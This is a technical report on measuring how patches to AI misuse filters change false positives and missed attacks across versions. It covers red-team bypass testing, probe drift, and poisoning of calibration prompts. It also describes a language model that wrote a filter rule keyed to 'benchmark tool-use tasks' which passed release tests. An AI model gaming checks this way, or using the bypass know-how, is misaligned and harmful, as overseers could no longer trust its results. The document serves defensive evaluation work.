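| Old miss rate | New miss rate | Harmful tests per version |
|---|---|---|
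| 2% | 6% | 370 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 4,700 |
| 2% | 2.5% | 13,800 |

The first row matches the earlier example, in which raising the threshold tripled the miss rate, so a modest test would probably detect the increase. The miss rate doubles in both the second and third rows, but the third needs about four times as many tests because its starting miss rate is lower.

Running the same attacks through both versions and comparing the results attack by attack can reduce the number of attacks needed. Suppose the new version misses everything the old one missed, plus another 0.5% of attacks. Every result that changes then changes from caught to missed, and about 1,600 attacks are enough to detect the rise from 0.5% to 1%. If the two versions miss entirely different attacks, the operator still needs about 4,700. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons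 because they can provide this reduction with no extra testing when both versions face the same questions.

Testing a new kind of attack adds much more information than testing another variant of the same attack, because variants tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose an operator reaches 4,700 tests by writing 100 variants of each of 47 bypasses, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.5. Those tests are equivalent to only 4,700 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 93, independent tests. In a real reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct margin of error was three times the one that ignored the grouping, which means the test had about a ninth as much information as its size suggested.

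The same caution applies to harmless requests. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.42%, from one wrong block in 238 prompts. The true rate could be from about 0.01% to 2.3%, which in the example service would mean between 1,000 and 230,000 wrong blocks a month.

### Keeping the test separate from the patch

A test stops being informative once developers have used it to design the patch. Uber designs a change on one set of examples and checks it on another. The second set has three parts: clear cases that the filter must always get right; attacks and difficult borderline cases; and live traffic. A patch has to meet preset limits on all three, so a large gain on one can't make up for missing the limit on another.

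Pal and colleagues also tested whether their improvements carried over to new data. They split a set of labelled messages into three parts, rewrote the filter's rules after studying its errors on the first part, and scored the new rules on the second. They then did the same with the second and third parts. The miss rate, which here includes off-topic requests, fell from 11.5% to 5.1% and then to 2.7%. The false-positive rate fell from 4.8% to 2.7% and then rose to 3.9%, though that rise was only about four messages. The drop in misses therefore reflects more than fitting the rules to known errors.

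Khan and colleagues let a language model propose changes to their wrapper. The model had seen only failures from benchmarks, and it wrote one rule that began "For benchmark tool-use tasks". The rule passed the automatic release test because unsafe answers on a separate set of benchmark tasks fell from 1.1% to zero and refusals didn't rise. A human reviewer would have had good reason to question the rule, since real users don't describe their work as a benchmark task.

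Even a private validation set becomes less reliable if developers keep testing patches against it. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a bad patch, and a team submits 20 different bad patches, the chance that at least one will pass is about 64%. Operators should log every attempt, including failures, and keep a final set of tests that they run only on the version they intend to release.

### When the model changes under the filter

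A filter's behaviour can change even if nobody patches it. Some filters score requests with a probe that reads the main model's activations. When the company updates the main model, the activations change, so the same probe can give the same request a different score.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how the false-positive rates of probes changed across 16 updates of public models. They trained a probe on each old model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then used the same probe and threshold on the new model. They also tested two of the updates on a second collection of prompts, for a total of 18 comparisons. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one.

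In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe's ranking accuracy (the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one) barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911. This can happen because ranking accuracy doesn't depend on the threshold. If an update adds five points to every score, the order stays the same, but many harmless prompts cross the threshold.

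A drop in detection is more dangerous because users wouldn't complain about it. After one update of a Mistral chat model, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost no change in ranking accuracy. An operator who monitored only ranking accuracy would have missed both problems.

Shire and Kim repaired the probe by scoring 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new model and moving the threshold so that it flagged 1% of them again. This restored the false-positive rate in all nine comparisons in the first phase of the study, including the worst case, but it didn't always restore detection. In the worst case, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 79.1% after it, when it was flagging far more prompts of all kinds. With the new threshold it caught 35.1%, slightly less than before the update. Operators therefore need to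 rerun the tests on harmful prompts after resetting a threshold.

Developers also need to protect the stored prompts. If an attacker replaces ten of the 1,000 with harmful prompts that score very highly, those ten make up the entire 1% of stored prompts that the filter may flag. The threshold then rises above the scores of all the harmless ones. In the tests, the probe then caught no more than 1.7% of harmful prompts.

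Many of the large shifts came from turning a raw language model into a chat model, which is a bigger change than most product updates. In the second phase, which mostly covered updates between chat models, only three of nine comparisons crossed the researchers' limits, although the phases differed in other ways too. A classifier that reads only text wouldn't drift for this reason. But Anthropic and OpenAI both use classifiers that read activations, so the filter needs a new release test with each model update, even if its code hasn't changed.

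Providers may change a hosted model without announcing it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security check the next. The researchers thought a hidden infrastructure change might be the cause, but the trial was small and manual, and ordinary variation between answers could also explain the result. A business that puts its own filter around another company's model can run the same tests every day, repeating each request several times, to distinguish real changes from this variation.

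### Shadow running, staged release and stop rules

A patch that passes these tests can then run in shadow mode, where it scores live requests but the old filter still decides what to block. This is particularly useful when a patch that loosens the filter also retrains the classifier, because reviewers can't tell from the old version's logged scores which requests the new one would release. In shadow mode, they can label a sample of those requests while the old filter is still blocking them.

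Shadow mode can't show how people will respond to the new filter, because the old one still makes the decisions. Attackers can't discover an opening in the new filter until it takes over. The record of long conversations is also incomplete, because if the old filter stops an exchange at the third message, there is no fourth for the new one to score.

The next step is a staged release to a small share of users. The operator should assign versions by account, not by request. If 5% of requests went to the new version at random, an attacker who kept resending the same prompt would reach the new version about once in every 20 attempts. Uber uses the same saved copy of the policy from shadow mode through full release, so nobody can make an untested edit between stages.

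Stop rules specify which results will halt the release. The operator should write them before the release starts, when nobody is under pressure to explain away a bad number. The narrow tightening patch from the earlier example should produce about 54,000 wrong blocks a month across the whole service. With the patch released to 5% of accounts, there would be about 90 wrong blocks a day, plus one or two correct ones. A rule that stops the release at more than 120 blocks in a day would rarely trigger by chance. If the patch instead doubled wrong blocks from the original 50,000 a month, there would be about 167 a day, and the release would stop on the first day. The count should exclude repeats, because a single program that keeps retrying could otherwise trigger the rule.

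No such count works for a patch that loosens the filter. In the earlier example, the higher threshold adds 40 misses a month across the whole service, so a release to 5% of accounts adds two, and the operator may not learn of either. Testers should therefore keep attacking the new version throughout the staged release and try every successful attack on the old version too. As soon as a serious attack works on the new version but fails on the old one, the operator can stop the release and return the affected accounts to the saved copy of the old filter.

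## Keeping a record of net safety across versions

Release tests and stop rules help an operator decide about one patch. After ten patches, some that loosened the filter and some that tightened it, the operator also needs to know whether the current filter is better overall than the first. This requires a measure that counts both false positives and missed attacks, and working copies of old versions.

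### A formula for expected loss

An operator can estimate each version's expected loss per month as

the sum over harm categories of (attempts × miss rate × harm per success) + harmless requests × false-positive rate × cost per wrong block

The first part is the harm from attacks the filter misses, and the second is the burden on legitimate users. Harm per success means harm beyond what the attacker could have done with other tools. Common hacking questions and requests for help with a biological weapon are in separate categories because one successful request for weapons help could do far more damage.

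| Term | How to estimate it | How attackers can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Harmful requests blocked, plus estimated misses | More people try once a bypass is public |
| Miss rate | Fresh attacks and labelled samples of traffic | They find or share a bypass |
| Harm per success | Experts judge what the answer adds to other tools | They pick more damaging targets |
| Harmless requests | Total traffic minus estimated attempts | Very little |
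| False-positive rate | A labelled sample of blocks | They submit attacks worded like ordinary requests, so that retraining blocks both |
| Cost per wrong block | Time lost, tasks abandoned, user surveys | Very little |

Attempts are hard to count because the operator sees only the ones the filter blocks. If the filter blocks 980 harmful requests and its true miss rate is 2%, attackers made 1,000 attempts and 20 succeeded. If the true miss rate is 50%, they made 1,960 attempts and 980 succeeded. An error in the estimated miss rate therefore causes an error in the estimated number of attempts.

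Harm per success, like a severity grade, falls as public tools improve. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a filter, matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Anthropic's July rules for Fable 5 followed a similar idea. They aimed to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find, and classed searches those models could do as low-risk.

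The operator's own model upgrades raise the harm per successful attack. To compare two filters, the operator should use the same harm figures for both. Otherwise a competitor's release could lower those figures and make the newer filter look safer. The operator can estimate today's risk separately, using current figures.

A wrong block might delay a user by two minutes if a fallback still answers the question, or by a day if it stops an overnight coding job. An operator that switches from refusals to fallbacks can shorten the delay without changing the false-positive rate.

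### Counting projects instead of requests

A single answer is rarely enough to cause serious harm. Suppose a project needs five different answers, and the attacker can try twice for each. If each try has an independent 2% chance of success, the attacker gets all five answers in about one in ten million projects. If the attacker has a universal bypass that raises the chance to 60% per try, they get all five in 42% of projects. Counting successful requests understates this difference, because the bypass makes each request only thirty times as likely to succeed.

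*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could argue that a model's safeguards keep the risk of large-scale harm below a set level. Testers try to get answers to a list of harmful requests and record how long each bypass takes. The developer adds that time to the time a whole harmful project would take with an unprotected model, then estimates how many attackers would persist that long. Finally, it subtracts the harm attackers would do without the model.

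Suppose ten people a year start a project that takes 40 weeks without AI and 10 weeks with an unprotected model, and everyone who persists succeeds. In this invented example, 2% would persist for 40 weeks and 30% for 10 weeks, so the unprotected model raises expected successes from 0.2 to 3 a year. A filter that adds six weeks of searching for bypasses makes the project take 16 weeks. If 10% would persist that long, the filtered model adds 0.8 expected successes a year instead of 2.8.

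Now a patch loosens the filter so that finding bypasses takes two weeks instead of six. If 22% would persist for 12 weeks, the model predicts two more successes a year, even though the miss rate on a fixed set of attacks might not have changed.

Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and its main input, how long attackers will persist, comes from expert judgement. The model best suits attacks that take a long time. If an attacker can do serious harm with a few answers in one afternoon, counting requests is more accurate.

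### When a patch pays for itself

Suppose a patch to the filter in the running example cuts the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.1% but raises the miss rate from 2% to 3%. The patch results in 40,000 fewer wrong blocks and 10 more successful attacks each month.

If all the attacks are equally harmful, the patch reduces expected loss as long as one successful attack does less harm than 4,000 wrong blocks. At two minutes per wrong block, that is about 133 hours of users' time. An attack that yields a slightly better phishing email probably does less harm than this, and one that helps somebody make a nerve agent does far more.

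This calculation assumes that attackers don't change their behavior. Suppose instead that somebody finds a bypass created by the patch, that it works 60% of the time, and that half the attackers start using it. If each half makes 500 attempts, the bypass produces 300 successes and the other attackers get 15. Successes have then risen by 295, from 20 before the patch to 315, and the break-even point falls to 40,000 ÷ 295, or about 136 wrong blocks, which take up about four and a half hours of users' time.

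Meanwhile, the number of harmful requests the filter blocks falls from 980 to 685. An operator who tracked only this number could conclude that attackers were giving up.

The operator can attribute those successes to the patch only if the bypass fails on the old version. If it works equally well on both versions, the old filter would have let through 310 attacks, and the patch adds only five. The break-even point is then 8,000 wrong blocks. Running the bypass on a saved copy of the old filter can therefore reverse the operator's judgment of the patch.

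Before release, the operator can only estimate the chance that such an opening exists. If it is 10%, the expected number of extra successes is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 295 = 38.5, most of which come from the unlikely case where the opening exists. The patch is then worthwhile if one success does less harm than about 1,040 wrong blocks.

### How small losses add up

Operators often accept a patch if it is almost as safe as the version it replaces. If each patch may raise the miss rate by up to 0.5 percentage points, eight patches that all meet this limit can raise the rate from 2% to 6%, or from 20 misses a month to 60.

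Comparing each version with its predecessor also makes the loss hard to detect. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% takes about 13,800 attacks per version, by the sample-size method used earlier, while detecting the full rise from 2% to 6% takes only about 370. If the operator instead required every version to stay within 0.5 percentage points of a frozen reference version, the second of these patches would break the rule.

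Drug regulators have the same problem. When giving patients a placebo would be unethical, a company can run a non-inferiority trial to show that its new drug is at most slightly less effective than an existing one. The largest acceptable shortfall is called the margin. If each new drug becomes the standard for the next, small losses can accumulate until a new drug works no better than a placebo. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report from the US Congress's audit office, calls this "biocreep". The closest parallel to software versions may be coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns that efficacy could decline if companies test each generation of stents only against the one before.

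Evidence that biocreep has happened is weak. GAO found no sign of it among 18 drugs that the US regulator, the FDA, had approved based on non-inferiority trials. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) collected results from 63 completed trials and found that the new treatments did slightly better on average than the old ones.

But the margins themselves may give little protection. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, simulated what would happen if 69% of new treatments were slightly worse than the standard. They used the margins from 174 real trials, and in the median trial, a treatment that passed had a 56% chance of being worse than the standard. So drug standards may have held up mainly because most new drugs were good. An operator can't assume the same of patches designed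 to block less, since many of them will probably miss at least a few more attacks.

### Choosing and keeping a reference version

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated repeated updates to a program that diagnoses a disease. It compared several rules for accepting an update. Each rule allowed accuracy on either sick or healthy patients to fall by up to five percentage points, provided accuracy on the other group improved.

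In one simulation, each update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measures switched roles with each update. In another, the proposed updates improved at first, then repeatedly got worse and better. The table shows the share of sick patients that the final version detected.

| Rule for accepting an update | Steady small losses | Early gains, then cycles |
|---|---|---|
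| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every accepted version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the latest version let detection fall by more than seven points in the first simulation. Comparing only with the first version prevented this, but much of the early improvement was lost in the second simulation, because the filter could get much worse and still beat the original version. Only the comparison with every accepted version worked well in both simulations.

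That rule can also delay good updates. When Feng and colleagues simulated updates that were all large improvements, it accepted them more slowly than the latest-version rule did, and average detection over the whole period was 75.3% instead of 77.1%. For a filter, the delay would mean more wrong blocks while a good patch waits for approval.

A practical compromise is to keep the first version and the best later one as references. FDA officials told GAO that they would usually keep the original comparison drug in later trials unless a newer one had proved superior. Similarly, an operator can add a new reference only when a version has clearly reduced misses, not when it has merely stayed within the allowed loss.

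The operator also has to test the references again each time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that methods for limiting accumulated errors can fail when the data change over time. Attackers constantly change their methods, so a reference that missed 2% of attacks in January might miss 10% of those in use by November. If the November version misses 4%, comparing it with the reference's January score would make an improvement look like a decline.

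To rerun a reference filter, the operator needs its code, written policy, thresholds and list of exceptions. If the filter reads the main model's activations, the operator also needs that model.

A weak test can make a bad patch look as safe as the reference. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a trial that is poor at detecting differences makes treatments look more alike than they are. This works against someone trying to prove that a new drug is better, but it helps someone who only needs to show that the drug isn't much worse. Similarly, testing filters on old attacks that every version blocks makes the versions look more alike than they are.

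The EMA's preferred remedy is a three-group trial of the new drug, the old one and a placebo. Such a trial is often unethical with patients, but an AI company can easily run its attacks on the new filter, the reference filter and an unfiltered model. If the attacks rarely work even on the unfiltered model, their failure against both filters is very weak evidence that either filter works.

### Measures that averages leave out

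A filter with a low average miss rate can still have a universal bypass, so operators should record how many hours skilled testers need to find one. Testers of Cunningham and colleagues' older pair of classifiers found four attacks that got answers to every question, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only such attack on the same group's exchange classifier took 100 hours. This suggests the exchange classifier is stronger, but one attack is too few to establish an average.

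The two-stage cascade had almost the same number of serious vulnerabilities per attempt as the exchange classifier, but testers found them faster, in 33 hours on average. An operator who recorded only the number per attempt would have treated the two designs as equally strong.

When testers find nothing, the operator should record the hours they spent as a lower limit on the time to a first discovery. For the final Constitutional Classifiers++ system, that limit is 1,736 hours. If discoveries happen at a steady rate, this result is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average of about one every 580 hours.

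Comparisons between different testing programmes are less reliable. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time the UK AI Security Institute needed to find a universal bypass had risen from minutes to several hours, about a 40-fold increase. The safeguards, models and attack methods all changed over that time. The time needed to find a bypass is most useful as a measure when equally skilled testers attack the new version and the reference in the same month.

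Attack effort can also be measured in money instead of testers' hours. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable bypass for four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers bypassed Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but found no universal bypass for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. A cost estimate can include computing time for automated attacks, which testers' hours leave out. But the cost of an attack falls as computing gets cheaper, so this measure also needs a reference version.

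The operator should also record how many days each known bypass stays open. In the example, the shared bypass adds 285 successes in a month, or nine to ten a day, so leaving it open for one more day does about as much harm as the patch's one-point rise in the miss rate does in a month. The count should start on the day the bypass first worked, which the operator can estimate by testing it on saved versions. Counting from the day somebody reported it would make an operator with a poor reporting channel seem to close bypasses faster than it does.

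Reopened bypasses deserve their own count, with a severity for each, because attackers already know them and need no new research.

### A record of five versions

In this invented record, attackers make 900 ordinary attempts and 100 severe ones a month, and the first two versions have the same overall error rates as in the earlier example. The operator calculates misses by testing every version with the same kinds of attack and applying the resulting miss rates to the monthly attempts. "More than 80" means testers found no universal bypass in 80 hours.

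| Version | Wrong blocks a month | Ordinary misses | Severe misses | Expert hours to a universal bypass | Reopened bypasses | Longest a known bypass stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: reference | 50,000 | 18 | 2 | 40 | n/a | 6 days |
| 2: higher threshold | 10,000 | 27 | 3 | 35 | 1 | 5 days |
| 3: exception for coursework | 8,000 | 27 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 12 days |
| 4: emergency patch | 60,000 | 18 | 1 | More than 80 | 0 | None known |
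| 5: retrained classifier | 12,000 | 27 | 1 | More than 80 | 1 | 2 days |

If the operator counts every successful attack as equal to 500 wrong blocks, version 3 has the lowest expected loss, at 24,500 wrong blocks, slightly below version 2's 25,000. Yet version 3 lets through three times as many severe attacks as the reference, and an expert can defeat it in six hours. The formula still favors version 3 because it gives severe and ordinary successes the same weight.

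Weighting ordinary and severe successes separately changes the result. If an ordinary success still counts as 500 wrong blocks, version 5 has the lowest expected loss whenever a severe success counts as more than 1,000. The operator therefore doesn't need to know whether the right weight for a severe success is 5,000 or 5,000,000. It can try a wide range of weights and see whether the best version changes.

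Compared with the reference, version 5 makes 38,000 fewer wrong blocks and misses one fewer severe attack, but it still misses nine more ordinary attacks. It is the better filter if the two improvements outweigh the extra misses. Someone who disagrees with the operator's choice can dispute that tradeoff directly, which they couldn't do if the record gave only a single net score.

Each row also needs the date, the main model behind the filter, the written scope and the number of tests. The operator should note any change in how it labels requests and rescore the old versions under the new labels.

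### Why a single score is not enough

Expected loss is hardest to calculate for the worst harms, because nobody has the data to tell a very small probability from one a hundred times smaller. Suppose a wrong block costs $1, and a successful request for help with a weapon occasionally contributes to a disaster costing $10 billion. A patch that prevents 40,000 wrong blocks saves $40,000, but suppose it also allows ten more of these requests to succeed. If one success in 100,000 contributes to a disaster, those ten add $1 million in expected harm, far more than the patch saves. If one in 10 million does, they add only $10,000, and the patch is worth making.

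The number of attempts is similarly hard to estimate. If ten times as many people are trying to misuse the model as the operator thinks, the same patch adds 100 successful attacks, and the break-even point falls from 4,000 wrong blocks to 400. The operator is also likely to miss the most skilled attackers when counting.

A single score also lets the team reporting it make a patch look good by assuming fewer attack attempts, lowering the estimated harm per successful attack, or raising the estimated harm per wrong block. This can happen without dishonesty, because each figure has a wide plausible range and people tend to choose values that favour their own work. The operator can reduce this problem by having someone outside the team set the figures before testing.

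EMA does not allow a company planning a trial to justify a wider margin on the hope that its new drug will be safer or more convenient than the old one. The company must set the margin in advance, and the regulator weighs any demonstrated benefits afterwards. For a filter, this would mean setting the acceptable rise in misses first, without considering how many complaints the patch might resolve.

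### A ceiling on severe misses

For the most dangerous categories, an operator can set a limit on misses and reduce false positives as far as possible without exceeding it. The operator then rejects any version that exceeds the limit, however many false positives it fixes.

Suppose the operator in the five-version record tests each version on 2,000 severe attacks and requires the top of the 95% range for the miss rate to be below 3%. The reference version passes, because 40 misses give a range of up to about 2.7%. Versions 2 and 3 fail, with miss rates of 3% and 6%. Versions 4 and 5 pass, and version 5 has by far the fewest wrong blocks of the three passing versions. This rule also stops an operator from passing a version by running too few tests.

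The ceiling needs a second condition, based on how many hours testers take to find a universal bypass. The operator might require that equally skilled testers take at least as long as they do with the reference version. Neither condition should apply to common hacking questions that weaker models also answer. For those questions, the expected-loss formula is a better guide, because a strict ceiling could wrongly block a great many requests for little benefit.

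Clymer and colleagues also set a ceiling, but on expected harm rather than the miss rate. The developer keeps testing after release and must act before its risk estimate exceeds the limit, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model. They assume this response takes up to a month. To check whether that is fast enough, they simulated a universal bypass that suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk passed the limit three months later, because each attacker still needed time to finish a project. A month would be far too long for harms that attackers can carry out in a few days.

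Setting a ceiling still requires judgement. Whoever chooses 3% over 1% has decided how many wrong blocks are worth accepting to prevent a severe miss, even if nobody writes that number down. Clymer and colleagues warn that estimates that are too cautious may "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. An operator may also treat the ceiling as permission to miss more attacks. If the current filter misses 0.5% of severe attacks, a team under pressure from complaints could let the rate rise sixfold before breaking a 3% limit. Comparing each version with the reference as well would reveal such a rise long before it reached the ceiling.

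A fixed limit on the miss rate also permits more harm when the number of attackers grows or the model behind the filter improves. If attacks double and each success does twice as much damage, a filter that still misses 3% of attacks allows four times as much expected harm. The operator therefore has to reconsider the limit with every major model release.

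## Judging a provider's changes from outside

A provider can track net safety because it has the traffic, the old versions and the attack results. Customers, researchers and regulators rely mostly on what the provider announces, plus what they can learn by sending prompts themselves.

### Questions for an announcement

FASHN AI's *[App & API] Improved Safety System to Reduce False Positives* (2025), a notice from a small image company, is typical of the information outsiders get. The company reviewed recent reports of false positives and retrained its moderation system. It expected a "noticeable improvement in overall accuracy", but warned that some false positives would remain for images involving children, lingerie or swimwear.

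| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Which earlier version is the baseline? | Almost any patch looks good next to an unusually strict version |
| On what traffic? | Hard test cases and ordinary use give very different rates |
| Did the rules change? | Newly permitted requests can account for most of a fall in blocks |
| What happened to misses? | A filter that blocks less may also catch less |
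| Who tested it? | A company can choose the tests that favour its patch |
| Under what attack? | Old attacks won't find openings that only the new version has |

FASHN AI's notice gives no rate for either kind of error and doesn't describe any tests. This matters because a miss could be a sexualised image of a child. A small company may not be able to pay for adaptive attack testing, but it could rerun the images its old version correctly blocked and publish the share that the new version still blocks.

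### What public change logs contain

Google Cloud sells a filter called Model Armor, which businesses put around their own AI systems. The *Model Armor release notes* list changes by date, and their emphasis shifts between 2025 and 2026. For three upgrades to the attack detector in 2025, Google promised better detection or higher quality and didn't mention false positives. In 2026, every time it announced a more accurate filter, it also promised fewer false positives. Only in the 31 March entry did it explicitly promise fewer false negatives too, although in a May entry it promised better detection of attacks. Google gives no error or detection rates for these changes.

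This pattern is consistent with complaints driving the patches. Google confirms this for the latest version in Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history*, which describes version 4, released on 18 September 2026, as minor updates "to address reported false positives". The entry doesn't mention misses, which may or may not have risen.

Customers can test this themselves. Google Cloud's *Set the filter version* explains that they can choose a numbered version, each response includes the version number used, and an old default stays available for 90 days after a new one replaces it. They can therefore send the same prompts, or develop the same attacks, against versions 3 and 4 on the same day. But Google will retire versions 1 and 2 in most regions on 17 December 2026, and customers there will no longer be able to compare version 4 with the filters of 2025.

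Even a numbered version may change after release. Google released version 3 in May, but its history for that version also lists a July upgrade to the filters for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content. A customer who chose version 3 in June may have had a different filter by August. Since 28 September, customers have also been able to write their own exceptions, so two businesses using the same version can get different results.

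AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published more figures when it added a new tier to its Bedrock filter in 2025. AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* reports recall, the share of harmful content caught, and balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless content allowed. Outsiders can use these to work out the rate AWS left out:

false-positive rate = 1 + recall − 2 × balanced accuracy

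AWS reports recall of over 78% and balanced accuracy of over 88% for 14 common languages. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the filter missed about 22% of harmful content and wrongly blocked about 2% of harmless content. The 2% figure is sensitive to rounding, because a balanced accuracy of 88.5% would lower it to about 1%.

For prompt attacks, AWS reports a 30% improvement in recall and a 16% gain in balanced accuracy over the old tier. If those are percentage points, the false-positive rate fell by about two points, consistent with AWS's statement that it was lower. So the new tier apparently missed fewer attacks and raised fewer false alarms, at least in AWS's own tests. Customers can check this by running both tiers, since they can choose when to adopt new capabilities and when to keep their current setup, according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*.

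Smaller entries can hide important changes. The *Changelog* (2025) of Lakera, a company that sells AI filters, lists an allow-list that "generalizes beyond fuzzy matching" alongside a change to reduce false positives. An allow-list is a set of exceptions, and a broader one gives attackers more to imitate. The entry doesn't specify how much broader the list became.

OpenAI's documentation for its moderation classifier describes a false-positive fix in more detail. An earlier version tended to label sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" as hateful whatever the subject was. OpenAI added 69,000 machine-written examples, some about groups of people and some about objects such as a black blanket. Average precision on hateful content, a measure that combines wrong flags and misses over all thresholds, rose from 0.417 to 0.551. This is evidence that the classifier got better at distinguishing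 hateful content from other content, rather than merely flagging less.

System cards usually contain much more than change logs, but companies tend to publish them with new models rather than patches. Anthropic's posts announcing its July and August patches to Fable 5 included far fewer test results than its system cards for Fable 5 and 5.1. Bug-bounty results also apply only to the version that participants attacked.

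### Azure OpenAI's content filter

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, with a filter that grades text as safe, low, medium or high in severity. In July 2025 the filter began to block a developer's prompt that asked GPT-4 to convert incident reports into structured data. It flagged the prompt for self-harm about 60% of the time, probably because the reports described injuries. A few weeks later the prompt passed consistently, though the developer had changed neither the prompt nor the settings. The developer, Donoher (2025), asked Microsoft's support forum for a history of updates to the filter in a post titled *Updates to content filtering?*

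If the block rate had still been 60%, five passes in a row would have happened only about 1% of the time, so something had almost certainly changed. The test can't show what. Microsoft might have retrained the classifier or changed the model whose answers the classifier also checks.

A volunteer moderator replied that there was no public change log and that Microsoft could adjust the classifiers without announcing it. A volunteer's reply is weak evidence of Microsoft's practice, and this one gave February 2025 as the date for a feature that Microsoft lists under March. But Microsoft's own list of changes to Azure OpenAI supports the main point. The list, which covers the older version of its portal and runs to May 2026, includes new filter features, such as one that detects personal information, but no retrained classifiers or error rates.

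An engineer at LG Electronics reported a similar change in January 2026. According to *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), the filter had rated Korean requests for the latest IT news and for news about Yemen as high-severity violence and blocked them, but now rated them low and let them through. The engineer asked whether this was an improvement, a loss of sensitivity or a deliberate change of policy, and whether LG could see a history of changes. A Microsoft moderator tested the filter and recommended settings, and the customer accepted the solution, but the public reply doesn't include a history of changes.

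Published rules help distinguish a policy change from a classifier change. Microsoft's default safety policies reserve the high-severity violence rating for content such as terrorist propaganda and plans for attacks. A request for IT news contains nothing of that kind, so if the same definitions applied in January, the classifier was wrong then and the change corrected it. Testing two harmless prompts can't show whether the correction also let harmful prompts through.

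The rules don't settle every case. Microsoft lists history among the safe contexts for violent terms, but it rates historical references to genocide as medium severity even when they don't endorse it, and its filter blocks content at that level by default. If the filter blocks a student's question about the Holocaust, an outsider can't tell whether the classifier made a mistake or followed the policy.

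Other changes can look like a patch to the filter. *Azure OpenAI Model Upgrades* (ShwetaI, 2025) describes how a Microsoft employee switched an application from one OpenAI model to a newer one and found that the filter now blocked its prompts. *How to explain the difference of behavior of Content filters* (Doumerc, 2024) reports that a filter worked in Sweden but never triggered in two other regions with the same settings. A customer needs to rule out differences in model, region and settings before attributing a change to a patch.

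### ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions

OpenAI has published much more about tightening ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions than about loosening them. These restrictions come mainly from the model's training, although OpenAI also reroutes some sensitive conversations to safer models. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated the default model to respond more carefully to signs of psychosis, self-harm and emotional dependence.

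On 14 October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company's cautious restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems" (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*). He said the company could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" and planned to allow erotica for verified adults around December (Axios, *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, 2025). After a backlash, he added that OpenAI had "no plan to change" its mental-health policies (Storyboard18, *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*, 2025).

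OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gives three results that measure the tightening in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems.

| Test | Compared with | Fall in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians rate hard conversations | GPT-4o | 39% |
| Estimate from recent traffic | GPT-5, August version | 65% |
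| Automated grader scores hard conversations | GPT-5, August version | 89% (from 73% to 8%) |

All three describe the same update, so anyone who quotes one also needs to give its baseline and test. Even the clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time across the topics they rated.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also compares the August and October models under known jailbreaks. Unsafe answers to prompts about violence fell from 5.8% to 3.2%, and the other three categories improved too. The addendum doesn't measure how often the new model treated an untroubled user as someone in crisis.

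Such errors could be common because real crises are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and noted that detecting a useful share of these conversations means tolerating some false positives. A detector that wrongly flagged even 1% of other messages would produce about a hundred false alarms for every real case, so if OpenAI used it to reroute conversations, nearly all of the people rerouted would show no such signs.

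Altman's October statements combined several changes that would need separate tests. Allowing erotica changes the scope of permitted content, and limiting it to verified adults creates a tier of users with looser rules. Treating people in crisis differently depends on how well the system can recognise them. Of these changes, only better recognition could reduce unnecessary restrictions without permitting anything new.

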